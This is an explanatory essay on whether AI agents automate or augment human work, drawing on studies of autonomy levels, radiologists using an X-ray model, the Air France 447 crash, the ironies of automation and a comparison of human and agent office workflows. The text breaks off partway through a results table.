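# Automation and Collaboration in AI Agents: What Human Workflows Show About Where Agents Help

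## What do automation, augmentation and collaboration mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans several steps toward a goal and carries them out with tools. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text, and the tools let it do other things, such as open a file, run code or click a button on a screen. Developers build agents to do work that people now do at computers. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* that discussions of that work usually offer two possibilities. Either the agent automates the work and takes the person's place, or it augments the person, who goes on doing the work with its help. Engineers, economists and software designers have all used these words, but not always with the same meaning.

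A basic chatbot answers a message with text and leaves the next steps to the user. If someone asks how to merge three sales files, it returns instructions. An agent given the same request opens the files, writes a short program to merge them, runs it, checks the result and corrects the program if something went wrong. In their study of agents, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues included only benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) that involve this loop of observing and acting.

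Many products do both, and no agreed definition separates them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to test agents, compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A system that merely calls a tool and one that pursues an objective through many steps can both be called agents, although they need different tests. The survey also cites a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users hesitated to give an agent any instruction because they could not tell how far it would go.

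### From a job to a single click

Suppose a manager at a retail company asks an analyst how the last quarter went. The analyst receives raw sales files, one from each store, and has to turn them into a clean spreadsheet and a short set of slides. This is a task, a piece of work with a stated goal, and it is one of many in the analyst's job.

The analyst follows a workflow to complete the task. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines a workflow as a sequence of steps toward a goal, each made up of one or more actions that achieve a distinguishable sub-goal. For the sales report, the steps might be gathering the files, cleaning the data, calculating totals, drawing charts and building the slides. Each step can be divided into smaller ones. Cleaning the data includes deleting duplicate rows and putting all the dates into one format, and deleting a row takes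 a click and a key press.

Work becomes understandable at the middle of this ladder. Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded 48 sessions of people doing office tasks. The average session contained about 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions, or 981 after merging runs of key presses and scrolls. Few of those actions mean anything alone, so the researchers grouped them into steps by purpose. For example, widening a column, putting a header in bold and adding borders are all part of formatting the sheet. A large step can also count as a task in its own right. If the analyst passes the cleaning to a junior colleague, it is one step in the analyst's workflow but the colleague's whole task.

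### O*NET and the task statement

O*NET, a database maintained by the US Department of Labor, is researchers' standard catalogue for the upper rungs of the ladder, from occupation to task. Each entry describes the knowledge, skills, work activities and tasks that one occupation involves, and the entries are grouped into 23 job families. Accountants, for instance, belong to the Business and Financial Operations family, and one of their tasks is to prepare adjusting journal entries.

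A task statement is a single sentence that says what the worker does and often why. For example, Credit Analysts "Analyze credit data and financial statements to determine the degree of risk ..." in lending money or extending credit. Survey respondents rate each task's importance to the occupation on a five-point scale, and O*NET publishes the average. Release 30.2, from 2025, contains 18,797 task statements, according to *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of how people configure agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. All but 846 have a valid importance rating.

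Studies of AI and work use O*NET for practical reasons. Its standard wording lets different research teams judge the same task. *Who Delegates to AI?* scores each task for its exposure to agents, then uses O*NET's ratings to combine the scores into one for the occupation, giving more weight to important tasks. O*NET also shares its occupation codes with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, so researchers can add employment and pay data for each occupation. Tasks are also a finer unit than occupations, and *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what workers want from agents, focuses on them because tasks within one profession can differ a great deal.

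The catalogue doesn't describe how workers carry out each task. Its sentence about credit analysts doesn't specify which program they use, what order they look at things in, or whether reading or judging takes more of their time. Shao and colleagues reasonably infer that the task involves data analysis, risk evaluation and decision-making, but to find out how the work is actually done, someone has to watch or record it.

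### The terms on the analyst's task

Automation means that the AI carries out a task of a given scope from start to finish, with no human doing any part of it. The analyst gives an agent the raw files and a description of what the manager wants, and later receives a spreadsheet and slides. People still have to write the request beforehand and should verify the output afterward, which means checking whether it is right. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) similarly observed that highly automated industrial plants still need people to supervise and adjust them.

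Augmentation means the AI helps a person who still carries out the task. The analyst might delegate one step, such as cleaning the files, and then draw the charts and build the slides alone. Or the analyst might do every step and ask the AI only for ideas about which chart to use.

Collaboration is augmentation in which the person and the agent exchange information and adjust to each other during the task. When they collaborate, the agent drafts a plan and the analyst removes a step. The agent starts on the files and reports that one store recorded its sales in a different currency. The analyst knows why, tells the agent which exchange rate to use, and meanwhile decides which comparisons the manager will care about. If the analyst only gave the agent one instruction to clean the files and collected the result, that would be augmentation without much collaboration.

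Autonomy is how far an agent can carry a task without human intervention. An agent may stop because it cannot do the next step, or because its developers built it to stop and ask. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues measure ability, as the most complex task an agent finishes alone at a chosen success rate. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) focuses on design. Under its definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

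Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the analyst is an operator who plans and drives the work while the agent helps on request, perhaps by suggesting a formula. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over any part of the work. A consultant answers the agent's questions and asks for changes, but may be unable to edit the work directly. An approver is asked for approval only in specified risky situations, which might include emailing the slides to the whole company. An observer can do little more than monitor the agent. The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels.

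### Symbiosis, levels of automation and mixed initiative

The idea of dividing thinking work between people and computers is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had tried to log his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. To compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, for example, he spent several hours calculating to put their data into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate, but his log is an early step-by-step record of office work. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He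 conceded that machines alone might eventually dominate thinking, and he put the interim at perhaps 15 years, adding that it might be 10 or 500.

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out a ten-level scale from human control to computer autonomy. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces a later wording of the scale. At the lowest level, the computer offers no assistance. At successively higher levels, it suggests one course of action, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, or acts unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, it ignores the human. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces current levels for agents back to this scale through the levels of driving automation. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single scale represents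 only cases in which more automation means less human control. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a calendar assistant that decided case by case how much to do for the user. At the time, some interface researchers wanted agents that acted for the user, while others wanted better tools for users to operate themselves. LookOut combined the two. It read each email the user opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct. Acting was worthwhile only if the probability was high enough to make its expected value greater than that of doing nothing. If unwanted help does three times as much harm as wanted help does good, the probability must exceed 75 per cent. The user could also start LookOut by clicking an icon. "Mixed initiative" means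 that either the user or the system can take the lead.

### Four places to draw the line

Researchers still distinguish automation from augmentation, but they have not settled where the line falls. One approach looks at who does the work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) builds on an economic model by Ide and Talamàs, in which AI is either a "co-worker" that performs tasks autonomously or a "co-pilot" that assists a human. It also cites the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo for a broader contrast between machines that take over tasks and technologies that create new tasks for people. That contrast concerns how much work there is for people across an economy, so the analyst could not apply it to one afternoon's report.

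Wang, Shao and colleagues distinguish augmentation from automation by how much of the task a worker hands over to AI. In augmentation, the worker delegates a specific step, while in automation the worker relies on AI for the entire task.

Others base the distinction on how the user talks to the AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) uses conversations with Anthropic's model Claude that are sorted into patterns such as "directive" and "task iteration". It counts some patterns as automation and the rest as augmentation, then gives each O*NET task the label with the larger share of its conversations. The margin can be thin. One task is labelled augmentation with 48.2 per cent of conversations, against 47.9 per cent for automation.

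Shao and colleagues instead use a five-level Human Agency Scale to describe how much human involvement a task needs. The two lowest levels favour automation, and the upper three favour augmentation.

These definitions can lead to different labels for the same case. Suppose the analyst types one instruction to clean the files, accepts the result, and makes the charts and slides by hand. This is augmentation if we measure how much work the analyst handed over, since the agent did one step of several. But the conversation looks directive, and so like automation, because the analyst gave one instruction and accepted the result. If we go by who did the work, the agent was a co-worker for the cleaning and the analyst produced the report. The Human Agency Scale would not classify the episode, because it rates how much human involvement the task calls for, and the analyst may have been more or less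 involved than that.

Where a researcher draws the line between automation and augmentation depends partly on what they can see. If the analyst receives a full draft in one exchange and spends the next hour rewriting it in another program, the chat log will look like automation. A screen recording would capture that hour, but recordings are expensive, and Wang, Shao and colleagues collected theirs on only 16 tasks. Shao and colleagues covered 844 tasks by asking workers and AI experts for ratings, which are judgements about the work rather than observations of it. Percentages of "automation" from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies drew the line in the same place. Even then, the size of the task matters. An agent that cleans the analyst's files unaided has automated the cleaning and augmented the report, and Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue on similar grounds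 that automation and augmentation are not mutually exclusive.

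## Is the choice between automation and collaboration a false one?

The case for calling the choice a false one is that an agent can automate a small task while augmenting a person's work on a larger one. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes a program for bubble sort, which orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. The agent can write the program alone, but if a lecturer wants it for a lecture on algorithms, the agent has only augmented the lecturer's work. The lecturer still has to work out what the students already know, which ideas to introduce first and how long to spend on each.

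### From a sorting program to a course

The table lists these two tasks with two others, and each task contains the one above it. The program and the lecture are examples from Wang and colleagues. The division of labour is just one that a lecturer might choose.

| Scope of the task | Who does the work | Who checks it | The agent's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implement bubble sort | The agent | Automatic tests, which run the program on lists with known answers | Automation |
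| Build a classroom demonstration of sorting, with code, timings and a chart | The agent | The lecturer, who runs it and reads the code | Automation |
| Prepare the lecture on algorithms | The lecturer, using the agent's demonstration and some draft slides | The lecturer, perhaps with a colleague | Augmentation |
| Teach the whole course | The lecturer and teaching assistants, with an agent's help on some materials | The department, through exam results and student feedback | Augmentation |

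In this example, the line falls between the demonstration and the lecture. A more capable agent might move it down the table, and a lecturer who likes writing code might move it up. Whether the agent automates or augments depends on the row, which is why Wang and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum.

Tasks also differ in how easily their results can be checked. A test can show in a fraction of a second whether a list is in order, but whether a lecture suits a particular group of students can't be tested this way, and the lecturer may only find out when they look puzzled. Wang and colleagues point out that automation reduces human effort during a task but increases the need for oversight.

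Whether an AI system automates or augments does depend on the scope of the task, but this argument is easy to overuse. Almost any system augments somebody if we define the task widely enough, because a person still does part of it. A university that replaced its teaching assistants with agents could truthfully say that it had augmented its lecturers, but the assistants might reasonably object that this ignores their own replacement. Knowing that the label changes with the scope also doesn't tell a designer what to build for a task whose scope is already settled.

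### The objection from Autor and Manyika

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, the economist David Autor and the Google executive James Manyika (2025) take up that designer's problem and accept much of the scope argument. They agree that one product often combines automation and collaboration, as in a car whose transmission changes gear unaided while its safety systems help the driver watch the blind spots. They also don't think collaboration is always better, since people want an elevator to run without their help. But they hold that AI "can't do both at the same time in the same task", and that someone therefore has to choose.

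Their reason is that the two kinds of tool require opposite levels of expertise from the user. An automation tool has the expertise built in, so the user doesn't need any, which means the tool must work almost every time. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, is of little use to someone without medical knowledge, but it can be worth having even if it is far from perfect, because the doctor remains in charge and can allow for its faults.

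When a tool designed to do a whole task sometimes fails, its user still needs the expertise to catch the failures. But the tool gives the user little chance to practise that expertise, and may offer no explanation that the user could question. Autor and Manyika conclude that failed automation tools also make bad collaboration tools. They can leave an expert worse off than before. Such a tool might be described as "augmentation" at some wider scope, but that doesn't help the person who has to take over from it.

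Autor and Manyika compare imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon, and expect that AI won't be able to make the full jump for most of the next decade. Their argument doesn't need this forecast, which is the weaker part of the essay. A person who has to catch a tool's failures has the same problem whether it fails once in ten uses or once in a thousand, and the problem may be worse when failures are rarer.

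### Radiologists and CheXpert

Autor and Manyika's first case is CheXpert, an AI model that reads chest X-rays. They write that radiologists became less accurate when they used it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the experiment behind this claim in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, but they found that access to the AI's predictions made no significant difference to accuracy on average.

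That result is still surprising because the AI was good. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read past cases. For each case, the radiologist saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI estimated the probability that each condition was present. Medical records rarely settle whether a condition was present, so the researchers scored both the AI and the radiologists against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86 per cent.

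When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the average gap between their assessments and the AI's shrank by about 18 per cent. But the effects on accuracy cancelled out, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Although the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 per cent, they didn't combine this information well with the AI's predictions.

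To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form:

*new log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × own log-odds*

Someone who combined the information correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and would count as evidence from the AI only what it added to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much too little weight. This alone couldn't have made them worse, since someone who adjusts too little in the right direction still gains something. The harm came from treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

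Suppose one patient in ten has some condition, and the AI estimates a 30 per cent probability for this patient. Taken alone, that is a reason to think the condition is more likely than usual. But the radiologist may have already seen the shadow that led to the AI's estimate and used it to reach an estimate of 50 per cent. The AI's estimate should then probably lower the radiologist's, but a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise theirs instead. The researchers calculate that ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's would lead a radiologist to adjust the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5 per cent of readings.

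Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read which X-rays, given how the radiologists actually behaved. They concluded that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI", with the AI alone deciding many cases. Even if missing a condition were extremely harmful, radiologists should be involved in only about half the cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction.

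This supports one half of what Autor and Manyika say but fits poorly with the other. For any single X-ray, it was usually better to choose between the machine and the person than to combine them. But Autor and Manyika blame the tool's design, and want one that can explain its output and discuss a disagreement. The tool in the experiment gave only probabilities and couldn't answer a radiologist's questions, so the results can't show that the kind of tool they want would have done better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest training as a possible remedy, and say it is an open question whether their finding applies to generative AI, which produces text or images.

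### Pilots and plant operators

The essay's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disengaged, as designed, and the two copilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. They raised the nose too far and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Autor and Manyika quote the engineer and historian David Mindell, who observes that the aircraft was still sound. The crew could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level, but they faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages and couldn't make sense of them.

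Autor and Manyika see two failures here. The autopilot had kept the pilots out of the work and then returned it to them abruptly, and the pilots were out of practice. The official investigation partly supports this. According to the magazine Flying, the investigators said that the problems had "completely surprised" the pilots. FlightGlobal reports that they attributed the excessive control inputs to startle and shock when the autopilot disconnected, and said that a lack of training in high-altitude handling had worsened the problem. A lack of training is not quite the same as a loss of skill, though heavy use of an autopilot makes both more likely to go unnoticed. We also can't judge from a single crash whether autopilots make flying more dangerous overall, because that leaves out the flights on which they prevented an error.

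Autor and Manyika contrast this with the head-up display, a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. It combines the aircraft's direction, pitch, power and airspeed into one symbol that shows where the aircraft is heading. The pilot keeps flying the aircraft, so a display failure during landing doesn't cause a sudden handover. They say airlines have found that pilots using these displays have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts than automatic landing systems do. Autor and Manyika give no figures, and a fair comparison would need landings in similar weather.

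The scope argument also applies to the head-up display, which they call a pure collaboration tool. Without one, a pilot reads several instruments and combines the readings mentally. The display automates that step and leaves the flying to the pilot. Its success may owe a lot to how its designers divided the work.

Bainbridge had described the handover problem a quarter of a century before the crash. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mostly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators. A designer who regards people as unreliable still expects them to do the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which usually means monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

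Both jobs are harder than they sound. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost the skill to control the process by hand. Operators also have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal. And they lack a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, while someone who must act at once has only the readings to go on.

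Monitoring is also difficult. Studies of attention had found that even a highly motivated person can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that a company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then expect the operator to know when its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. She also mentions an experiment in which computer help made a system perform worse, because the operator still made all the decisions and had to check the computer's as well. Somewhat similarly, the radiologists took about 4 per cent longer when they had the AI's predictions.

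*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies, found that these problems persisted in newer systems that were faster and more reliable. Because the review relied on published cases, it could not estimate how common the problems were.

### The same scope, with and without a person on call

The scope argument and the objection to it don't contradict each other. Wang and colleagues compare tasks of different sizes, while Autor and Manyika consider a single task. A person can consistently believe that an agent automates the sorting program and augments the lecture, and that the lecturer has to decide for each task whether to aim for automation or augmentation.

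Part of the objection is true by definition, since an agent can't both automate and augment the same task in one performance of it. But it can automate that kind of task on one occasion and augment it on another. A hospital that reads thousands of chest X-rays, for example, need not handle them all the same way. Agarwal and colleagues' best policy sends some X-rays to the AI and others to a radiologist, and Horvitz's calendar assistant made a similar choice with each email.

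The part that isn't true by definition concerns failed automation, where much depends on whether a person must stay able to step in. Suppose an agent prepares the analyst's whole quarterly sales report on Thursday and the manager needs it on Monday. The analyst checks it on Friday, finds a wrong total, and has the agent correct it. Now suppose the agent works through the night, using sales figures to order new stock for every store, and the analyst is on call in case something goes wrong. Both are automation, but only the second requires the analyst to stay able to step in while the agent works.

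On Friday the analyst can take an hour to recognise a mistake. On call, the analyst has to notice the problem quickly, find out what the agent has already ordered, and know how to do the ordering by hand. Bainbridge thought automation would erode these abilities. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, giving them practice on a simulator, and having the machine shut down automatically where that is cheap and simple. The last suggestion suits a lot of office work because an agent, unlike an aircraft in flight, can stop halfway through a spreadsheet with little harm.

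Having time to check the agent's work isn't complete protection, though. An analyst who never cleans a sales file may eventually stop noticing when a total looks wrong. A lecturer's situation is closer to the pilot's. Even if an agent prepared the entire lecture well, the lecturer might be unprepared to answer a student who asked why the program passes over the list more than once.

There is no strong reason to keep a person involved in a task when a test can catch the errors and trying again is easy, as with bubble sort. But if someone must take over partway through, Autor and Manyika have the stronger argument, and it makes sense for that person to keep doing enough of the work to stay good at it. The evidence for this comes from cockpits, control rooms and one experiment with an image classifier, so it may not fully apply to agents that can explain what they have done.

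Whether people can understand an agent's work is partly a design choice. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that true collaboration poses different technical problems from automation, such as making agents fast enough for an exchange and making their intermediate steps visible. They imagine coding agents that produce only compiled programs, machine instructions that people can hardly read, instead of source code. Such an agent might have the same scope and success rate as today's, but a programmer could no longer open the result, see how it worked and change a line.

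### From one stage to the next

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, Raisch and Krakowski (2021) accept that an organisation must choose either automation or augmentation for one task at one time. But they add that over a longer period, or across several tasks, each tends to lead to the other.

One of their examples is Symrise, a fragrance company. For two years its master perfumers worked with an AI system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for combinations of ingredients that appealed to particular groups of customers. The perfumers confirmed some of the connections, rejected others and added their own. Once this collaboration had produced a model that seemed reliable enough, the company automated the generation of ideas for new fragrances. That automation led to new collaboration on the tasks before and after it. The perfumers now enter each customer's requirements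 into the system, then choose one of its formulas and refine it, sometimes through hundreds of rounds with the machine.

The bank JP Morgan Chase followed a similar path in recruitment. Its human resources managers spent a year working with an AI system to identify which characteristics predicted good performance and to remove biased predictors. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, but managers still made the final selection. Raisch and Krakowski expect such a system to need people again when conditions change. For example, if bankers come to need data-science skills that past employees lacked, a model trained on data about those employees will assess candidates on the wrong characteristics.

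Bainbridge's worry applies to that return, because a company that has automated a task for years may no longer employ anyone who can rework it. Raisch and Krakowski warn of this and of the opposite mistake. Augmentation is expensive, often fails, and keeps human biases in the process, yet managers who have invested heavily in it may respond to failure by investing more.

Raisch and Krakowski's account fits Autor and Manyika's canyon better than one might expect. Both companies reached automation through a long period of collaboration and didn't try to automate fully at the start. However, the two cases are illustrations drawn from published accounts and don't include a comparison with companies that went straight to automation. Some of the reasons Raisch and Krakowski gave for expecting people to stay involved are also dated. In 2021 they wrote that a machine was limited to the specific task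 for which it had been trained, which is hardly true of a language model. Their argument that somebody has to set the objectives and take responsibility for the result has held up better.

### Changing the workflow

Kellogg and Ramakrishnan (2026), in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation*, think both sides are wrong to start by taking the workflow as given and asking who should do which part. They say dividing up tasks made sense when AI mostly helped employees with one task at a time, but agents can now carry out substantial parts of a workflow. They think companies should therefore redesign workflows around agents, and aim at new products and markets as well as lower costs. Because each redesign takes a large investment, they advise choosing a few workflows, based on factors such as strategic importance, technical fit and the risk of replacing workers.

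*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) gives a good reason to look beyond single tasks, since it finds that help with separate tasks tends to produce local gains. People draft documents faster, but the documents still wait for approval, and quicker analysis still feeds into slow decisions. An analyst might finish a sales report in an hour instead of a day and see no benefit if the manager only reads reports on the first of the month. A redesign could replace the report with figures the manager can query at any time.

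But somebody will still have to decide, for each step of the new workflow, whether an agent does it alone. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan write that people are increasingly supervising these systems. Bainbridge described the difficulties of supervision, and giving that job to more people makes the choice between automation and collaboration more pressing. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan's advice is better read as a recommendation to design the workflow first and then divide the labour.

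In *Can machines replace human workers?*, Fernández-Macías (2026) also looks at how employers organise work, but is more doubtful about how much of it machines can take over. Fernández-Macías divides labour into an operational component, which is carrying out procedures that someone can specify, and an agentic component, which is interpreting situations, using judgement and adapting. ("Agentic" here describes human workers, not AI agents.) In this account, machines can replace only the operational component, so whether a machine can take over a job depends less on what the job is about than on whether an employer has already reduced it to fixed procedures. The historical example is Taylorism, in which managers break work into prescribed steps and workers follow them. Fernández-Macías suggests that workers have typically lost their discretion in this way before machines were introduced.

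The argument is conceptual, and its claim about AI is open to challenge. Fernández-Macías holds that AI only simulates agency, because a system with real agency could refuse and resist as workers can. That may be right, but a manager who wants a correct sales report has little need for an analyst's ability to refuse, unless someone asks the analyst to falsify the figures. If simulated judgement is good enough to handle a store that reports in the wrong currency, it can replace human judgement for that purpose.

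The point about organisation doesn't depend on this claim. Lists of tasks leave out how the work is organised, and two retailers may organise it differently even if their analysts have identical job descriptions. At one, each store sends the analyst a differently arranged file, with notes that only the analyst knows how to interpret. The other made all its stores adopt a single format years ago, and so had done much of the automating before it used an agent.

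## How do agents and people differ when they do the same work?

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang and colleagues compared 48 recordings of hired professionals with 64 runs by AI agents on the same tasks. People and agents went through mostly the same steps in the same order, but used very different tools. The agents were much faster and cheaper, but got much less of the work right.

### Sixteen tasks, three people and four agents

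The 16 tasks cover five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They include checking attendance records, matching invoices, writing a quarterly financial report and designing a logo. Most of the tasks come from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. Each task has instructions, input files and a program that scores the work at several checkpoints, so workers can get partial credit. The tasks ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment with its own websites for sharing files, sending messages and managing projects.

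Wang and colleagues left communication and decision-making out of their comparison because they were mainly studying agents that work alone. An analyst's job includes both. For example, an analyst has to find out what the manager really wants to know. The comparison therefore covers only the part of office work that ends in a finished file or working software.

For each task, the researchers hired three people through the freelance site Upwork. All had a relevant education and were doing related work at the time, and they could use any software they liked, including AI tools. The agents were the commercial products ChatGPT Agent and Manus, and OpenHands, an open-source system designed mainly for coding. The researchers tested OpenHands with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for a total of four agents. Each agent attempted each task once.

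Three people and one run per agent are too few to say much about any single task. The models are also several generations old. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents and people differ than of how large the differences are today.

### From clicks to workflow steps

A recording tool saved each person's mouse and keyboard actions, along with screenshots. Wang and colleagues then converted each recording into a workflow. They first merged actions, which cut the average human session to 981 actions. For example, two clicks within a tenth of a second became one double click.

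Next, they split each session wherever the screen changed sharply. They measured the change as a mean squared error:

*MSE = (1/n) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²*

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values of the same pixel in two consecutive screenshots, and *n* is the number of pixels. Typing a number into a cell changes only a few pixels, so the error is close to zero. Switching from a web browser to a code editor changes nearly all of them, so the error is large and marks a boundary. But zooming in on a page also changes nearly all of them, even though the person is still doing the same thing.

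The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 removed these false boundaries by merging neighbouring segments that belonged together. The researchers describe such segments as having consistent screens, tools and goals, but in their published prompt they only ask the model to decide whether two screens focus on the same software. If the model followed that prompt literally, it might count cleaning the data and drawing the charts as one step when an analyst did both in one Excel window, but as two when the analyst changed programs in between.

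The model then built the hierarchy from the bottom up. It wrote a goal for each small segment, summarised groups of these goals into the goal of a larger step, and continued until it reached the whole task. The researchers found that this produced more accurate descriptions of the larger steps. The hierarchy also lets them compare two workflows in outline or in detail.

To check the results, the same model judged whether the actions in each step fitted its goal and whether the step was distinct from its neighbours. In people's workflows, 92.8 per cent of steps passed the first test and 83.8 per cent the second, compared with 95.6 and 98.1 per cent in agents' workflows. The model was evaluating its own output, and its instructions were lenient, counting any attempt to move towards the goal as a fit. But the researchers also checked workflows by hand and agreed with the model fairly well. Cohen's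 kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 for fit and 0.78 for distinctness.

The recordings of agents were less complete than those of people. ChatGPT Agent and Manus show users only their written reasoning and some screenshots, so the researchers had to infer these agents' actions.

### Matching two workflows by hand

To compare two workflows, the language model pairs the steps that do the same job, and a person corrects the pairs. This gives two scores. The first is the share of steps across both workflows that have a match, and the second is the share of matched steps that come in the same order in both.

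Suppose that an analyst and an agent both prepare the quarterly sales report. Their workflows might line up like this:

| The analyst's steps | The agent's steps |
|---|---|
| (no match) | 1. Install software packages |
| 1. Gather the store files | 2. Gather the store files |
| 2. Clean the data in Excel | 3. Run a program that cleans the data and calculates the totals |
| 3. Calculate the totals in Excel | (also matches the agent's step 3) |
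| 4. Draw the charts | 4. Draw the charts |
| 5. Build the slides | 5. Build the slides |
| 6. Reread the manager's request | (no match) |

Five of the analyst's six steps and four of the agent's five have a match, which makes nine out of 11, or 82 per cent. The matched steps all come in the same order, so the order score is 100 per cent. It would be lower if the agent had built the slides before drawing the charts.

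The cleaning itself consists of smaller steps. The analyst opens each file, deletes the duplicate rows, corrects the dates, pastes everything into one sheet and looks it over. The agent writes a program, runs it, fixes an error and prints the first few rows to check them. Only the final check appears in both lists, so two of the nine smaller steps match (one from each list), or 22 per cent. An analyst who cleaned the files by writing a program would have much more in common with the agent.

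### The same outline with different tools

Wang and colleagues report that, in real workflows, people and agents shared 83.0 per cent of their steps and kept those steps in the same order 99.8 per cent of the time.

The headline figure of 83.0 per cent probably leaves out agents that got stuck. It equals the average of separate scores for the five skills, and only one of those scores is below 74.6 per cent, the figure for all pairs of a person and an agent in a more detailed table in the paper. The same table gives 84.4 per cent for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person used no AI. Two people doing the same task shared 83.5 per cent of their steps, so an agent that finished was about as similar to a person as another person was.

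Agreement was highest in engineering, at 90.0 per cent, and lowest in design, at 72.1 per cent. The design score was not significantly above 50 per cent, which the researchers treat as chance. In design work, people browsed templates and adjusted shapes on a canvas, while agents set up software and wrote the code for a web page.

Agreement at this level is weaker evidence that agents and people work alike than it seems, because the task largely determines the steps and their order. A worker has to find the sales figures before charting them, for example, so almost any competent worker would go through these steps in roughly this order, whether they used a spreadsheet, a program or a pencil.

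Agents wrote programs to do the work in 93.8 per cent of cases. In most of the other cases, the agent got stuck looking for files before the main work began. People used a mixture of tools, including Excel, PowerPoint and the design app Figma. To design a company's landing page, one agent drew an image with a basic graphics library, another wrote HTML (the code behind web pages), and ChatGPT Agent used an image generator. In one design task, ChatGPT Agent tried to use Figma, but it spent many steps working out the interface and then went back to writing programs.

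Agents shared 34.9 per cent of their smaller steps with people who programmed, but only 7.1 per cent with people who didn't. The 34.9 per cent is an average across four agents, ranging from 20.0 per cent for ChatGPT Agent to 60.0 per cent for OpenHands with GPT-4o. Each agent's share was at least three times as high with people who programmed as with people who didn't.

The researchers suggest that language models may be better at editing code than at moving things around on a screen. Writing a program makes checking a separate step, because the result isn't visible until the program runs, whereas someone who drags a heading across a page sees where it lands and checks the work while doing it. The proficient people in the study often stopped to check intermediate results, particularly when they were using programs. People also reread the instructions partway through, perhaps because they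 had forgotten a detail or wanted to avoid a wrong assumption about the next step.

People sometimes did more than the instructions required. Two of the three who built landing pages made them work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages suited only laptops. People also took more trouble over fonts, colours and layout, whereas an agent that produces a document from code may never see what it looks like.

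These differences matter for collaboration mainly when a person and an agent share a step. If the agent cleans the data in Python and the analyst draws the charts in Excel, they need only a file that both can open, though agents often failed when converting their work into Word or PowerPoint files. If the analyst and the agent clean the data together, they need a shared tool, which Wang and colleagues point out must support both code and clicking.

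### Quality, speed and cost

The table shows the average success rate for each skill, in per cent. The last column gives the rate for the best of the four agents, which varied by skill.

| Skill | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3 | 52.1 | 71.9 |
| Engineering | 91.7 | 25.0 | 41.7 |
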